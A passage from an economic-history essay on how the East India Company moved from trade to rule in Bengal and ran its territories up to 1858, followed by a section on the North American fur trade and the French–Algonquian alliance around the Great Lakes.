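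This made it much cheaper for the Company to use force. It could recruit soldiers in India instead of shipping them from Europe, and pay them from a prince's taxes. Before the 1740s it had kept a few hundred soldiers at each of its main settlements to defend the walls. By the 1750s it had an army that could march inland. In Book V of *The Wealth of Nations*, Adam Smith dated "the spirit of war and conquest" among the Company's servants from about this time. In 1751 a freelance soldier was already trying to persuade British ministers that 2,000 Europeans could overthrow the government of Bengal.

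Historians disagree about how good the new army was. Marshall calls its first impact on Indian forces devastating. Roy (2025), in *Origins of Colonialism*, doubts that it could have beaten most of the regional states, especially if some had combined, and points out that the Company later lost several times to Mysore and the Marathas. The two views are fairly close, because Marshall also thinks the advantage was brief. Indian rulers quickly adopted the same methods, but Bengal was unlucky enough to face the Company's army before it had built a similar army of its own.

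The army, however, was at Madras. The Company operated in India through three separate councils, at Bombay, Madras and Calcutta. Welsch argues that years of small wars had made the Madras council keen on military action and given it some skill at it, while Calcutta still focused on trade, and its profits helped pay for the fighting in the south.

### Calcutta and Plassey, 1756 to 1757

Alivardi Khan died in 1756 and his grandson Siraj ud-Daula, who was in his early twenties, succeeded him. The English were slow to recognise the new nawab, went on abusing the passes and strengthened Fort William without his permission. When they rejected his ultimatum, he marched on Calcutta. One contemporary account in *Bengal in 1756-57*, S. C. Hill's collection of documents, puts his army at 50,000 to 60,000 men, with 250 cannon and 500 elephants. The garrison had about 500 men and muskets for half of them.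 Most of the officers fled to the ships. The soldiers they had abandoned broke into the officers' quarters and got drunk, and the fort fell on 20 June.

That night the nawab's men shut their prisoners in a small cell, later notorious as the Black Hole of Calcutta, where many suffocated. *Battle of Plassey* (Hambly, 2023) gives the traditional figure of 123 dead out of 146, which many historians consider too high. Hambly thinks the nawab probably did not know what was happening.

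Siraj probably attacked to punish a disobedient subject and had no idea what the Company could bring from Madras. In Powell's model, a concession like Fort William can lead a declining power to strike while it still can, but Siraj does not seem to have thought he was losing ground. After the victory he boasted to the Dutch that he could exterminate ten such nations as the English, and he went home without preparing Calcutta against their return.

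The Madras council sent a force under Robert Clive, a former Company clerk who had made his name in the southern wars. He retook Calcutta on 2 January 1757, and on 9 February the nawab signed a treaty that restored the Company's trading privileges. The Company could have stopped there if it had wanted only to protect its trade.

Clive continued his campaign partly because Britain and France were at war again, Siraj favoured the French, and the French expected reinforcements in the Bay of Bengal. In March Clive defied Siraj by capturing Chandernagore, the French settlement upriver from Calcutta. He then set about having Siraj replaced as nawab.

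Siraj had many enemies at court, including the Jagat Seths and Mir Jafar, a senior commander who had married into Alivardi's family. In a secret treaty that June, the Company promised to make Mir Jafar nawab. He promised to exclude the French from Bengal and to pay £1 million to the Company for the sack of Calcutta and another £500,000 to the city's European residents. Privately, he also promised large sums to the members of the Calcutta council and to the British forces.

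The armies met on 23 June at Plassey, more than 90 miles upriver from Calcutta. Clive had about 3,000 men, some 800 of them Europeans. The nawab had perhaps 50,000, but Mir Jafar's troops, who could have surrounded the British line, stood aside to see who would win. After a morning of cannon fire and a heavy downpour, the nawab's men attacked once, failed and fell back in disarray, and the British advanced on their camp against little resistance. Hambly puts the British dead at about 28 and the nawab's losses at perhaps 500. One of Mir Jafar's men caught Siraj after he fled, and Siraj was dead within ten days of the battle.

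Much of the nawab's army stood idle at Plassey, so the battle is weak evidence of what drilled infantry could do. It is better evidence of how much money the victors could gain. The British army and navy each received about £275,000 to share out. Clive received £234,000, and later also £30,000 a year in rent that the Company had owed the nawab for land near Calcutta, making him the Company's landlord. His lump sum alone was more than the £192,000 that all the Company's shareholders together received each year in the early 1760s, when the dividend was six per cent.

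### Three depositions and a tax cut

Mir Jafar had promised more money than he had. The compensation and the army's and navy's shares came to £2.05 million, not counting the personal gifts, and Clive later valued the whole province at a little over £2 million a year. In 1760, soon after Clive went home, the Calcutta council replaced Mir Jafar with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim.

British merchants and their Indian agents had meanwhile pushed into the trade in salt, betel nut and tobacco inside Bengal. The imperial grant had never covered this trade, but they claimed exemption from duty on it, and since Plassey no nawab had been strong enough to make them pay. Mir Qasim instead abolished inland duties for everyone, so that Bengali merchants could compete on equal terms.

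This cost the Company nothing, since its own goods were already exempt from duty. But it ended an advantage held by the Company's servants, and they went to war over it. Self-defence explains that war less well than any other step between 1756 and 1765.

Mir Qasim lost several battles in 1763, had his British prisoners at Patna killed, and fled to Awadh. There he allied with Awadh's ruler, Shuja ud-Daula, and the Mughal emperor Shah Alam, who had lost control of his own capital. In October 1764 Hector Munro led a Company army of 850 Europeans and 5,300 sepoys, with 20 field guns, against the allies at Buxar, west of Bengal, and won. The allied army was much larger and fought hard, which makes Buxar a much better test of the Company's infantry than Plassey.

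The council had already put Mir Jafar back on the throne. When he died early in 1765, it recognised his young son in return for more presents and a treaty confirming the duty-free inland trade. The Company's men had now installed a nawab four times in eight years, and each time they or their colleagues had been paid. These payments did not bind the officials who came next, and councillors who hoped to go home rich in a few years behaved much like Olson's roving bandits.

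### The diwani

Clive returned to Bengal as governor in May 1765. That August, Shah Alam granted the Company the diwani, the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and the neighbouring provinces of Bihar and Orissa, home to about 20 million people. In return the Company would pay the emperor 2.6 million rupees a year, about £310,000, and allow the nawab 5.3 million, about £640,000, for his court and government. The Company would keep the rest. The emperor gave up little, because Bengal had been paying its tribute irregularly for years.

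As early as January 1759, Clive had written to William Pitt, the minister running Britain's war, that 2,000 European soldiers would be enough for the Company to take over Bengal. Britain would need to send few men, he explained, because Indian soldiers would readily join for better pay than their own rulers offered. But he doubted that a trading company could hold such a large territory without the state's help. Pitt told Clive's messenger that the plan was workable. However, he thought the Company unfit to have Bengal's revenue, and he feared that the Crown's control of it would endanger British liberties.

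Clive expected the revenue of Bengal to bring the Company far more than its trade did. Bowen (1987), in *Lord Clive and Speculation in East India Company Stock, 1766*, traced the letters that Clive sent home in September 1765. In them he gave some friends a figure of £4 million a year, which was the gross revenue, and others a figure of £2 million, which was what he expected the Company to keep. He told one director that the £2 million was clear of all civil and military costs, but he told another correspondent that those costs had still to come out of it and would leave at least £1 million. The Company's trading profits at about this time were £400,000 a year according to its chairman and £500,000 according to its accountant.

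Even Clive's lowest figure was at least twice the profits of trade, and the Company kept the trade too, which it could now supply by buying cloth with Bengal's own taxes. At first the revenue matched his hopes, as net receipts from Bengal rose from £606,132 in 1764–5 to £2,550,094 in 1766–7. But he had expected civil and military expenses together to stay below £600,000 a year in peacetime, and by 1770–1 the army in Bengal alone cost £1,093,006.

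### What the directors wanted

By the 1740s the directors in London wanted their old trade protected from the French and otherwise left alone. They increased the supply of recruits and asked the government for warships and troops, but ordered their employees to use these forces only for defence. They warned repeatedly against meddling in Indian politics or acquiring territory, because they couldn't imagine a commercial gain that would justify the expense.

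They had no way of enforcing this. News of the diwani left Calcutta on 2 October 1765 and reached London on 19 April 1766, so a governor who asked for instructions would wait a year or more for the answer. Officials in Bengal could plead an emergency, and a new nawab was already in place by the time anyone in London objected.

Clive's investments show that he knew about the Company's prospects in Bengal before investors in London did. On 17 April 1765, he wrote from Madras to his agents in London, partly in the Company's cipher, telling them to put his money into its stock. He had not yet reached Calcutta, and the emperor's grant was four months away. The letter went on a ship sailing out of season and took eleven months, but it still arrived a few weeks before the official news. Bowen found from the records of Clive's attorneys that they borrowed £54,600 to buy shares. In 1766 the Company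 raised its dividend from six to ten per cent.

Besides distance, the directors had to contend with the shareholders, who elected all twenty-four of them every year. After one bitter contest in 1758, the new majority stopped the ships that were about to sail and cancelled their predecessors' appointments to the government of Bengal. Smith thought many people bought shares less for the dividend than for a vote, which gave them influence over who got posts in India. Such shareholders did not want the Company's servants punished for enriching themselves, and servants who came home rich could buy shares too.

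In February 1764 the directors ordered their servants to give up the inland trade in salt, betel nut and tobacco. A year later the Calcutta council signed the treaty with Mir Jafar's son that guaranteed this trade. The directors called the treaty an express breach of their orders and told the council to renounce the privilege. In the same correspondence they approved the diwani without hesitation, on the ground that the nawab's government had collapsed. Although they were sincere enough in condemning the conduct that had caused the collapse, they kept the province.

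The British government behaved in much the same way. It had no policy of conquest in India but, as Marshall says, never reversed a conquest. The directors told a minister in 1756 that the duties the government collected on Asian goods were worth four times the shareholders' dividend, and the Company was also one of the great corporations that helped to manage the national debt. Ministers could not let it fail, so when its servants got into a war, they could count on help from the navy and the regular army without justifying the war in advance. This support could make them bolder even if none of them had planned it that way.

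### Why the Company turned to rule

The East India Company's servants had provoked the nawab of Bengal for years before he attacked, and every major step after the treaty of February 1757 went beyond what defence required. Bengal had not collapsed before the Company intervened. The worst disorder came after Plassey, and the Company's own men caused much of it. In the oldest British explanation, the Mughal empire collapsed into disorder, the French threatened, a violent young nawab attacked, and a company of peaceful merchants had to take up arms and then could not safely put them down. This is partly right, since the directors wanted peace, the nawab took Calcutta, and even Clive seems to have had limited aims in 1757.

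Marshall attributes the conquest mainly to those men. He calls it a classic case of "sub-imperialism", meaning expansion by people at the edge of an empire, for their own reasons and against the wishes of the centre. This explanation fits events best from 1757 onwards, and it is hard to see what else would explain the war of 1763. It explains the timing less well, because the Company's servants had wanted to get rich since the Company was founded, and for fifty years after Aurangzeb's death they did so by cheating the nawab's customs officers rather than by overthrowing him. Some other cause must explain how they came to have an army.

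The rivalry with France explains how the Company gained the military means to conquer Bengal better than it explains why the Company used them. French officers were the first to show that a European company could rent out an army in return for tax revenue, and fear of French attack persuaded London to send more troops. But British forces had completely defeated the French in southern India by 1761. The war with Mir Qasim, the battle of Buxar and the grant of the diwani all came later, when there was no serious French threat left in Bengal.

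Since the 1980s, C. A. Bayly and other historians of India have looked for the causes on the Indian side. In their account there was hardly a conquest. Indian merchants, bankers, officials and princes allied with the Company for their own reasons, and it rose to power within Indian politics. Bhattacharya had similarly argued in 1954 that by the 1750s so much of Bengal's commerce depended on the English that leading merchants sided with them when they had to choose. Strong evidence for this view includes the bankers' part in the plot, the sepoys in the Company's ranks, and the Company's continued use of the nawabs' own administration to collect taxes.

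Many Indian historians reject this account. Sushil Chaudhury argues that the British mattered much less to Bengal's economy before 1757 than the account requires, and that they engineered the crisis of 1756–7 for their own purposes. Welsch, too, says that Clive stirred up the plot at the nawab's court. Who approached whom may matter less than what the plotters expected to get. Mir Jafar and the bankers wanted a different nawab, not a foreign tax collector. Nawabs had been replaced before, as when Alivardi seized the throne in 1740 with the Jagat Seths' support. The plotters' cooperation explains how 3,000 men could topple the ruler of Bengal in 1757, but it doesn't explain why the Company had taken his place by 1765.

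Roy argues that Indian rulers wanted the Company as an ally because they were short of tax revenue. Most of the warlike states lay in dry regions with poor harvests, fought one another for revenue, and needed outside help to do so. This explanation fits the Deccan better than Bengal, which was wet and rich. Roy also argues that the Company could recover from defeats because its coastal settlements had food, credit and safety from inland armies. This fits Bengal well, since the Company lost Calcutta in June 1756 and retook it the following January with soldiers brought by sea. Roy's earlier paper, *Rethinking the origins of British India* (2010), argues that only the Company, among all the powers competing for eighteenth-century India, really succeeded in turning economic strength into military strength.

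Philip Stern's *The Company-State* (2011) argues that the Company had been a kind of government since the seventeenth century, rather than a trading firm that later became one. Peers (2012), in an enthusiastic review, lists some of the evidence. The Company struck coins and put down a rebellion at Bombay, and in 1687 it gave Madras a mayor and twelve aldermen. Its officials there also decided who might carry an umbrella. On this reading, Plassey was much less of a break than it seems.

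Stern's argument helps explain why a firm of cloth merchants already had soldiers, courts and rent collectors, and why its employees did not think it absurd to accept the office of tax collector, but it cannot explain why the Company took over Bengal when it did. The Company had claimed the right to govern for most of its existence, and had fought Child's War partly to win a dominion. Yet the directors of the 1750s, who had the same charter rights and a far better army, told their employees to stay out of Indian politics. Roy makes the related objection that the Company was also a risk-averse business, and that some directors thought territory was a waste of money.

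Of the five things that can turn a trading power into a conqueror, rivalry changed first. The French had traded in India for decades without much effect on Bengal, but the war that began in 1744 brought regular troops to the south and led both companies to raise sepoys with Indian revenue, which lowered the cost of force within a few years. (The end of Mughal power had lowered it earlier, but for half a century the nawabs kept the Company in check without the emperor's help.) The division between those who decided and those who paid was older than either change. It became dangerous once the Company's servants had an army to hire out and learned from Plassey how much they could earn with it. The Company's own aims changed last. In 1757 it still chiefly wanted cloth, and it did not take the taxes as well until 1765. Its need for Bengali labour did not change. Weavers still had to make the cloth,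 peasants had to grow the crops that paid the taxes, and the nawab's bankers and revenue men knew how to collect them, so the Company had good reason to keep the people of Bengal where they were.

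## What the Company did once it ruled, 1765 to 1858

Five years after the grant of 1765, Bengal was suffering one of the worst famines in its history, and the Company was still collecting the land tax. By Olson's reasoning, the grant should have benefited Bengal's peasants, because a ruler who takes a share of every harvest loses money when harvests shrink, and the Company expected to keep collecting for a long time.

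### Buying cloth with Bengal's own taxes

Before the conquest, the Company had to bring silver to Bengal. Prakash, in *The Transformation from a Pre-Colonial to a Colonial Order*, describes the same pattern across Asia, where European merchants paid for goods mainly with precious metals. In the first half of the eighteenth century, gold and silver made up roughly three-quarters of the value of the Company's shipments to Asia.

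After 1765 the Company could pay for Indian goods with taxes. Collectors took rupees from Bengal's landholders, and the council in Calcutta spent most of this money on the army and the administration. It gave some of the rest to the Company's commercial agents, who used it to buy cloth and raw silk. The Company sold these goods in London and kept the proceeds. The weavers were still paid, but with money from other people in Bengal. The province as a whole got nothing from abroad for these goods, so trade had become partly a way of sending tribute to Britain.

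In September 1765 Clive told the directors to expect a clear gain of 12.2 million rupees a year, about £1.65 million. Romesh Chunder Dutt, an Indian civil servant who became a leading nationalist historian, discusses this letter in *Inland Trade of Bengal* and the next chapter. He considers Clive's scheme the start of an "Economic Drain" that was still impoverishing India in his own day. But Clive's forecast is a poor measure of the drain, because the army soon consumed much of the surplus.

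The Company sent very little silver to Bengal in the decades after Plassey, but Bowen (2009), in *Bullion for Trade, War, and Debt-Relief*, shows that the shipments were at times very large, especially after 1785, and that they paid for wars and debts in India as well as for goods. Some historians have written as if the shipments had ended for good. The Company sent £875,164 in silver to Bengal between 1816 and 1818, and in 1819 the directors decided to send another £500,000 from their commercial profits in England to pay off debt in India. In those years the trade was helping to support the Company's government in India, although that government was supposed to have made the trade so profitable.

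As it gained power, the Company also changed how it bought cloth. Weavers had once been able to choose among English, Dutch, French and Asian buyers, and in 1700 Dutch merchants complained that nobody could coerce the weavers any more. *From Negotiation to Coercion* (Prakash 2007) describes how the Company replaced this market with force. Within months of Plassey, its agents were seizing cloth that weavers had made for the Dutch. They forced more and more weavers to work only for the Company, for well below the market price.

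### The famine of 1769 to 1770

The rains were light in late 1768. In 1769 the monsoon stopped early, and the winter rice crop, which normally supplied about 70 percent of Bengal's rice, failed across much of Bihar and of northern and western Bengal. A smallpox epidemic made things worse. At the end of 1769 rice cost twice as much as it had a year earlier, and in 1770 it averaged about six times its 1768 price.

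In January 1770 the governor, John Cartier, proposed waiving about 7 percent of the land tax in the districts worst hit by the famine. He dropped the idea ten days later because the revenue was still coming in. That spring the council raised the coming year's tax demand by 10 percent, on the advice of its chief Indian revenue official. The Company helped to pay for free rice in several towns, which fed about 3,000 people a day in Calcutta and Burdwan. It also bought 120,000 maunds of rice (about 4,500 tonnes) for its army, and many of its employees and their agents cornered local supplies of grain.

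Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, reported that net revenue had been higher in 1771 than in 1768. He admitted that the government had kept it up by force. One method was a customary levy that made surviving villagers pay the taxes of neighbours who had died or fled.

The traditional death toll is ten million, a third of the population, and the Environment & Society Portal still gives it as an upper estimate. It comes from guesses by Company officials, many of whom seldom left Calcutta. Nobody had counted the population, and many of the people missing from deserted villages had moved to better-off districts. The historian Rajat Datta puts the dead at about 1.2 million, or 4 to 5 percent of the population. The demographer Tim Dyson gives no figure, but thinks ten million is very unlikely and even five million may be too high.

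Even the lowest of these estimates is terrible, and the deaths hurt the Company's own business. In two textile districts, between a third and a half of the dead were spinners and weavers. In 1771, much farmland had no one to work it. A ruler thinking about revenue over the next ten years would have given up some of one year's revenue to keep these people alive.

*Measuring Colonial Extraction* (Nogues-Marco, 2021) cites historians who describe taxation under India's earlier Mughal rulers as flexible in bad years. Shah Jahan, for example, waived all taxes for two years during a famine around 1630. The Company collected taxes regardless of the harvest.

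Roy (2016), in *Were Indian Famines ‘Natural’ Or ‘Manmade’?*, warns against blaming colonial rule alone for India's famines. Governments had little money and little information about harvests, and moving grain was expensive. He notes that major famines became rare in the early twentieth century, though the British still ruled and the climate had not changed. This is a good explanation of why food ran short, but a much weaker excuse for the tax demand. A tax cut might have helped only the landlords, whom the Company hardly knew, but the council did not need better statistics to see that it shouldn't raise taxes in a famine.

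### Short careers and longer horizons

The Company expected to stay in Bengal, but its employees behaved like Olson's roving bandits. They hoped to go home within a few years, and disease killed so many Europeans there that waiting to get rich was risky. From 1757 to 1765, by Dutt's count, they took £2.17 million in presents for installing nawabs, not counting £3.77 million in compensation for losses.

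Even Clive, whom the directors had sent back to end these abuses, put his colleagues' profits first. On 18 September 1765 he and other senior servants signed a contract to run the trade in salt, betel nut and tobacco as a joint monopoly. They promised to continue for a year even if the directors ordered them to stop. The directors gave that order in May 1766, but the trade continued for about two more years.

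The British government acted only after the Company ran out of money. According to *From Ledger to Budget*, by the historian Michael Mann, the Company's finances deteriorated rapidly within a few years of the grant. It had been raising its dividend, and since 1767 it had been paying the government £400,000 a year for permission to keep its new territory. In 1772 it could not pay its debts and asked for help. Parliament lent it £1.4 million in 1773 and imposed conditions.

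The Regulating Act of 1773 put a governor-general and a council of four in charge of Bengal and gave them large salaries. It barred officials from taking presents, and barred those who collected taxes or judged cases from trading for themselves. Directors would serve for four years, with a quarter of the seats up for election each year, so that shareholders could no longer replace them all at one meeting. A companion act limited dividends until the Company had reduced its debts.

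Pitt's India Act of 1784 put the Company's government under a board of ministers in London. Lord Cornwallis, governor-general from 1786 to 1793, then paid revenue officials well enough to live without trading and enforced the ban on their doing so. These reforms made officials rely on a long career for their income rather than on making a quick fortune.

Cornwallis also tried to encourage landholders to invest for the long term. They had little reason to do so if the government would tax away the gains, a commitment problem that the Permanent Settlement of 1793 was meant to solve. It permanently fixed the sum that each of Bengal's zamindars, the hereditary landholders who collected the tax, owed the state. Because the Company had promised never to ask for more, a zamindar who cleared forest or dug a reservoir could keep all the extra rent.

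The Company kept the promise, which it could have broken without much fear of resistance. But the fixed sum was high from the start. Nogues-Marco cites an estimate that, after allowing for changes in prices, the land tax of Bengal and Orissa brought in a fifth more in the early 1790s than it had in 1757. The Company auctioned the estates of zamindars who fell behind on their payments, and many old families lost their land. The settlement also put no firm limit on what zamindars could charge their tenants, so the peasants got little of the benefit.

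Outside Bengal the Company mostly avoided such promises. In 1817 its own revenue board in Madras found that the government was taking 60 or 70 percent of the crop in some districts. The Company gradually lowered the rate there to a third in the 1820s, but collected so much more strictly that total revenue rose.

The Company took so large a share of the crop that it had good reason to pay for irrigation, but it spent about 3 percent of its Indian budget on public works of all kinds. It let old canals and reservoirs decay, and started restoring the great northern canals only in the 1830s. Nogues-Marco calculates that unskilled labourers spent nearly their whole wage on cheap grain in the first half of the nineteenth century. In 1595 they had spent 47 percent on food grains. Indian incomes had been falling long before Plassey, so the Company did not cause the whole decline, but its rule did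 not reverse it.

### Why disavowing conquest did not end it

The act of 1784 declared that schemes of conquest in India were repugnant to the wish, honour and policy of the British nation. It barred the governor-general from starting a war, or making a treaty that would lead to one, without orders from London. Yet the territory under direct British rule grew from 378,000 square kilometres in 1765 to 2.5 million in 1859.

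The act made an exception when an enemy had attacked, or was preparing to attack, the Company or a ruler it had promised to defend. News still took months to reach London, so the men in India decided what counted as preparation. Each new ally also gave the Company another frontier to defend and another set of enemies.

The Company's finances also encouraged conquest. Military spending averaged nearly 70 percent of its expenses in India between 1788 and 1858. The Company needed taxes to fund its army, and it needed the army to enforce payment and keep out raiders and rival armies. A hostile neighbour therefore threatened its revenue, and conquering him seemed to offer both security and more revenue. But the conquest created a new border, which needed more soldiers.

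Ministers disliked the expense of these wars but were more afraid of losing India. In 1773 people were already saying that its loss would bankrupt Britain. As Marshall puts it, military power, revenue and trade had been "fused together", and London would approve new conquests if refusing them seemed to endanger all three. Parliament had made it harder for officials to enrich themselves through war, but the government still had its own reasons for fighting.

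Most of the cost also fell on people who had no say. John Wilson, a member of the Royal Asiatic Society, wrote that Britain's Indian wars "have not cost our nation a single farthing", because India's revenues and credit had paid for them. The silver shipments show that he exaggerated, but a British voter who disapproved of a war in India seldom had to pay for it.

### Alliances that consumed the ally

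The Company often expanded through subsidiary alliances. An Indian ruler agreed to station Company troops in his territory and pay for them, and in return the Company protected him from neighbours and rebels. Under the stricter treaties he also had to accept a British agent, called a resident, at his court and let the Company conduct his relations with other states.

Under this arrangement, the allied ruler paid for part of the Company's army, which steadily weakened him. The troops took their orders from Calcutta, and paying for them left him less for his own army. He could also no longer look for another protector. When he fell behind with the payments, the Company asked for land instead. If he resisted, he would have to fight troops who were already in his country.

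Awadh, west of Bihar, accepted a British alliance and garrison after the battle of Buxar. Its payments grew, and in 1801 the governor-general, Richard Wellesley, made its ruler hand over about half his territory instead of paying. Nogues-Marco reports that within a few years the Company had raised land taxes in the ceded districts by 24 percent.

The nawab of Arcot, in the south-east, had borrowed heavily from British individuals, who lived off his revenues for decades. Wellesley annexed his lands in the same year. In 1800 the ruler of Hyderabad gave the Company the districts he had recently gained from Mysore, as payment for its troops, but he remained ruler of a very large state.

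Wellesley wanted to control the Indian princes as well as collect payment from them. Macmillan's *From the British East India Company to the British Empire in India* quotes his aim of depriving them of the means to form any alliance dangerous to British power. Each treaty served that aim because a prince who had given up his foreign policy could not join a coalition against the Company. In Powell's terms, a garrison at the capital is a concession that shifts the odds toward the Company in every later dispute. Many rulers accepted the garrison because they faced a more urgent danger, such as the Marathas or a rival for the throne.

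The Company also made surrender less painful by paying pensions to rulers it had displaced. These pensions and the cost of collecting taxes took about a fifth of its gross revenue.

### A company without a trade

Meanwhile the Company was losing its original business. British merchants and manufacturers wanted to trade with India themselves, and in 1813 Parliament ended the Company's Indian monopoly. The Company then competed with private traders until 1833, when Parliament ended its remaining monopoly, on trade with China. The Company stopped trading and from then on only governed India, in trust for the Crown.

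The Company's shareholders kept their dividend, now fixed at 10.5 percent a year and paid from Indian taxes before other expenses. India also took on the Company's debts. The act nearly eliminated any encompassing interest the shareholders had, since they would receive the same dividend whether Indian farming flourished or stagnated.

Nominal revenue in 1857–8 was four times what it had been seventy years earlier, mostly because conquest had brought far more people under the Company's rule and it had a profitable monopoly on opium. But costs had also risen, with interest on the debt alone taking more than a tenth of spending, and the Company's government was still not comfortably solvent.

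### Annexation and revolt

Lord Dalhousie, governor-general from 1848 to 1856, thought Indians were better off under British officials than under their own princes, and he wanted the revenue. He annexed the Punjab in 1849 after a war. He also applied the doctrine of lapse, under which the Company took over a dependent state if its ruler died without a natural heir. Hindu law allowed a childless ruler to adopt a successor, but Dalhousie refused to recognise several of these adoptions and so acquired Satara, Jhansi and Nagpur.

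In 1856 Dalhousie annexed what was left of Awadh, saying that its ruler governed badly. Awadh had been an ally for ninety years. The British had provided its garrison, taken half its land and repeatedly interfered in its government, so they were partly responsible for the bad government that Dalhousie cited.

Many soldiers of the Bengal army came from Awadh. They already had complaints about pay and service overseas, and a rumour spread that new rifle cartridges were greased with cow and pig fat, which would have defiled both Hindus and Muslims. In May 1857 regiments at Meerut mutinied and marched on Delhi, where they proclaimed the elderly Mughal emperor their leader. The revolt spread across much of northern India. Landholders and peasants joined it in Awadh, and the widowed queen of Jhansi fought the British, who had taken her state.

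Another leader, Nana Sahib, was the adopted son of the last head of the Maratha confederacy, who had surrendered in 1818 in return for a large pension. The Company stopped paying it when the father died. Such decisions saved money at first, but the remaining princes learned from them that a loyal ally could still lose everything.

The British put down the revolt with great brutality. The campaign cost more than a year's revenue, and they added the cost to India's debt. In 1858 Parliament transferred the government of India from the Company to the Crown.

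### The princes who kept their thrones

The British never conquered all of India. In 1859 several hundred princely states still covered 1.5 million square kilometres, nearly two-fifths of India, and had 48 million inhabitants. Their rulers kept their palaces and most of their taxes, and ran their own courts and police. But they had no independent foreign policy, could keep only the forces the British allowed, and had to listen to a British resident who might interfere in anything from the budget to the choice of an heir.

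Indirect rule was cheap for the British. A resident needed only a small staff, while direct rule required judges, tax collectors and police in every district. The prince paid for the administration and took the blame for its taxes. If direct rule of a poor territory would bring in 12 a year and cost 10, it would leave the British 2. If a resident would cost 1 and the prince would pay a tribute of 4, indirect rule would leave them 3 and save the expense of a war. Annexation would be much more attractive if the territory were rich enough to bring in 20 under direct rule.

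The map roughly fits this reasoning. Nogues-Marco's figures imply 32 people per square kilometre in the princely states and 58 in territory under direct rule. The British had taken most of the fertile plains and the coast, and left the princes much of the desert, hills and dry uplands. The fit is far from perfect, because luck and personal loyalty also mattered, and Dalhousie annexed some states whose rulers had not provoked him.

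The revolt gave the British another reason to leave the princes alone. Most of them had stayed neutral or helped to suppress it, and Dalhousie's successor, Lord Canning, called them "breakwaters" against the storm. In November 1858 Queen Victoria announced that Britain wanted no more territory in India and would respect the princes' rights. Canning then promised the leading princes that the government would recognise their adopted heirs. The British largely kept to this policy until they left in 1947, though no outside power was forcing them to. They had learned that they might need the princes again, and that frightened allies were of little use.

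## Why the North American fur trade lasted, 1600 to 1763

For as long as they wanted furs, European traders in the northern forests of North America needed the local peoples even more than the British in India needed the princes. Cod fishermen off Newfoundland began the trade by swapping knives and cloth for pelts. When beaver hats came into fashion in the late sixteenth century, merchants formed firms that dealt only in furs. The French moved up the St Lawrence and Ottawa rivers to the Great Lakes, and the Dutch and then the English traded from Albany, on the Hudson river. From 1670 the English-chartered Hudson's Bay Company bought furs at posts on the shore of Hudson Bay.

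### From the beaver pond to the hat shop

Hatters wanted beaver for its wool. Under its long, stiff guard hairs, a beaver has short, soft ones with tiny barbs, which lock together under pressure to make felt. Beaver felt kept its shape in the rain, which mattered when hats had wide brims. But a coating of keratin holds the barbs shut, and felt makers had to strip it off. According to Ann Carlos and Frank Lewis, economists who have studied the Hudson's Bay Company's records for decades, European felt makers tried boiling the skins with fats and acid, which spoiled the wool. Native families got a better result by wearing the skins for a year or more, which removed the guard hairs and broke down the keratin.

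In the winter of 1738, a Cree hunter might kill a beaver inland from York Factory, the Hudson's Bay Company's largest post. Women of his family would scrape the skin and sew it into a robe, which somebody would wear until the spring of 1740. The hunter would then take the robe to the Bay by canoe or sell it to a middleman going there. At the post, the visitors and the factor, the Company's chief trader, held a ceremony with gifts before trading. The Company priced everything in "made beaver", a unit equal to one prime beaver skin. On the official list, a gallon of brandy cost four skins and a blanket cost seven, though factors usually charged more.

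The Company's yearly ship carried the skin to London. That year, coat beaver, which had been worn, sold there for about 6.7 shillings each, and parchment beaver, which the hunter had only dried, sold for about 8.4. A hat maker could combine wool from both kinds, and the finished hat may well have gone to Lisbon, since Portugal imported 175,000 beaver hats from England in 1750.

Until the 1720s coat beaver, skins that someone had already worn, usually cost more than unworn parchment beaver. Then hatters learned to treat parchment skins with mercury salts in nitric acid, which damaged many hatters' nervous systems but made them less reliant on coat beaver. European traders still had no substitute for the rest of the work that Native people did. York Factory drew its furs from nearly a million square kilometres, where perhaps 8,600 people lived. A typical post on Hudson Bay had only 20 to 30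 men, who bought some of their food from Native hunters.

A European trapper would have needed wages, food and transport all year round. A Native family already lived in the forest and spent at most a quarter of its working time on the trade. It spent the rest hunting, gathering and preparing food, so the Company had to pay only for the extra effort. Hill (2010), in *Review of Commerce by a Frozen Sea*, writes that the English clearly understood how much more cheaply Native people could harvest beaver.

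Conquest would have added little to these profits. People who followed the game they hunted had no granaries or cash to tax, and a garrison large enough to control them would probably have starved. The Company's men were also at risk, because the people who came to trade could easily have overrun a post and emptied its warehouse. There was little violence, and Hill thinks this was because both sides wanted to trade again the next year.

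### A common world around the Great Lakes

The French called the country around the Great Lakes the pays d'en haut, or upper country, because it lay upriver from Montreal. They wanted its peoples as allies in war as well as customers. Many of these people were refugees from Iroquois attacks and lived in villages of mixed origin. In *The Middle Ground*, the historian Richard White (1991) calls them all Algonquians because most of them spoke Algonquian languages.

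White argues that the French and the Algonquians could neither command nor ignore each other. So each side tried to persuade the other by appealing to what it thought were the other's values. It often got those values wrong, but a mistaken idea still worked if both sides accepted it. The Algonquians called the French governor Onontio and addressed him as father, a word both sides used for generations without agreeing on what it meant. French officials thought that children owed a father obedience. Algonquians expected a father to be generous and to settle his children's quarrels, and they felt free to ignore his orders.

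Killings strained this arrangement the most. French law required the death penalty for murder. Among the Algonquians, the relatives of someone killed by an ally would usually accept gifts, which "covered" the dead, or a captive to take the dead person's place. After Native men killed two French traders near Lake Superior in 1683, the French officer Dulhut had two men shot, one for each victim. He then gave a feast for the local elders to make up for acting without their advice.

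Later the two sides found a compromise. In 1706, fighting at Detroit between nations that the French had settled there threatened to wreck the whole alliance. The French blamed an Ottawa chief, Le Pesant, and demanded that his people hand him over. They did so the following year, which gave the French a public submission. Le Pesant escaped almost at once, probably because the French commander let him, so the Ottawas got their chief back.

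This kind of diplomacy was slow and expensive. Louis Antoine de Bougainville, a French officer, complained of its "eternal little detail". But White observes that the French had most influence when they gave goods away and made peace between their allies, and least when they used force. According to a review in La Vie des idées of David Nichols's history of the Lakes peoples, Nichols thinks that the alliance favoured the Native side and that France spent a great deal on gifts to maintain it.

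White says that such a world needed an empire on one side, people without a state on the other, and a rough balance of power between them. Each side had to need or want something the other had, and be unable to muster enough force to get its way. Somebody also had to keep mediating. White (2006), in *Creative Misunderstandings and New Understandings*, gives the example of Étienne de Bourgmont, an officer who had been in charge at Detroit in 1706 and who used the same methods to negotiate a peace on the Great Plains in the 1720s. With no French missions or licensed traders there to maintain it, the peace collapsed after he went home to France.

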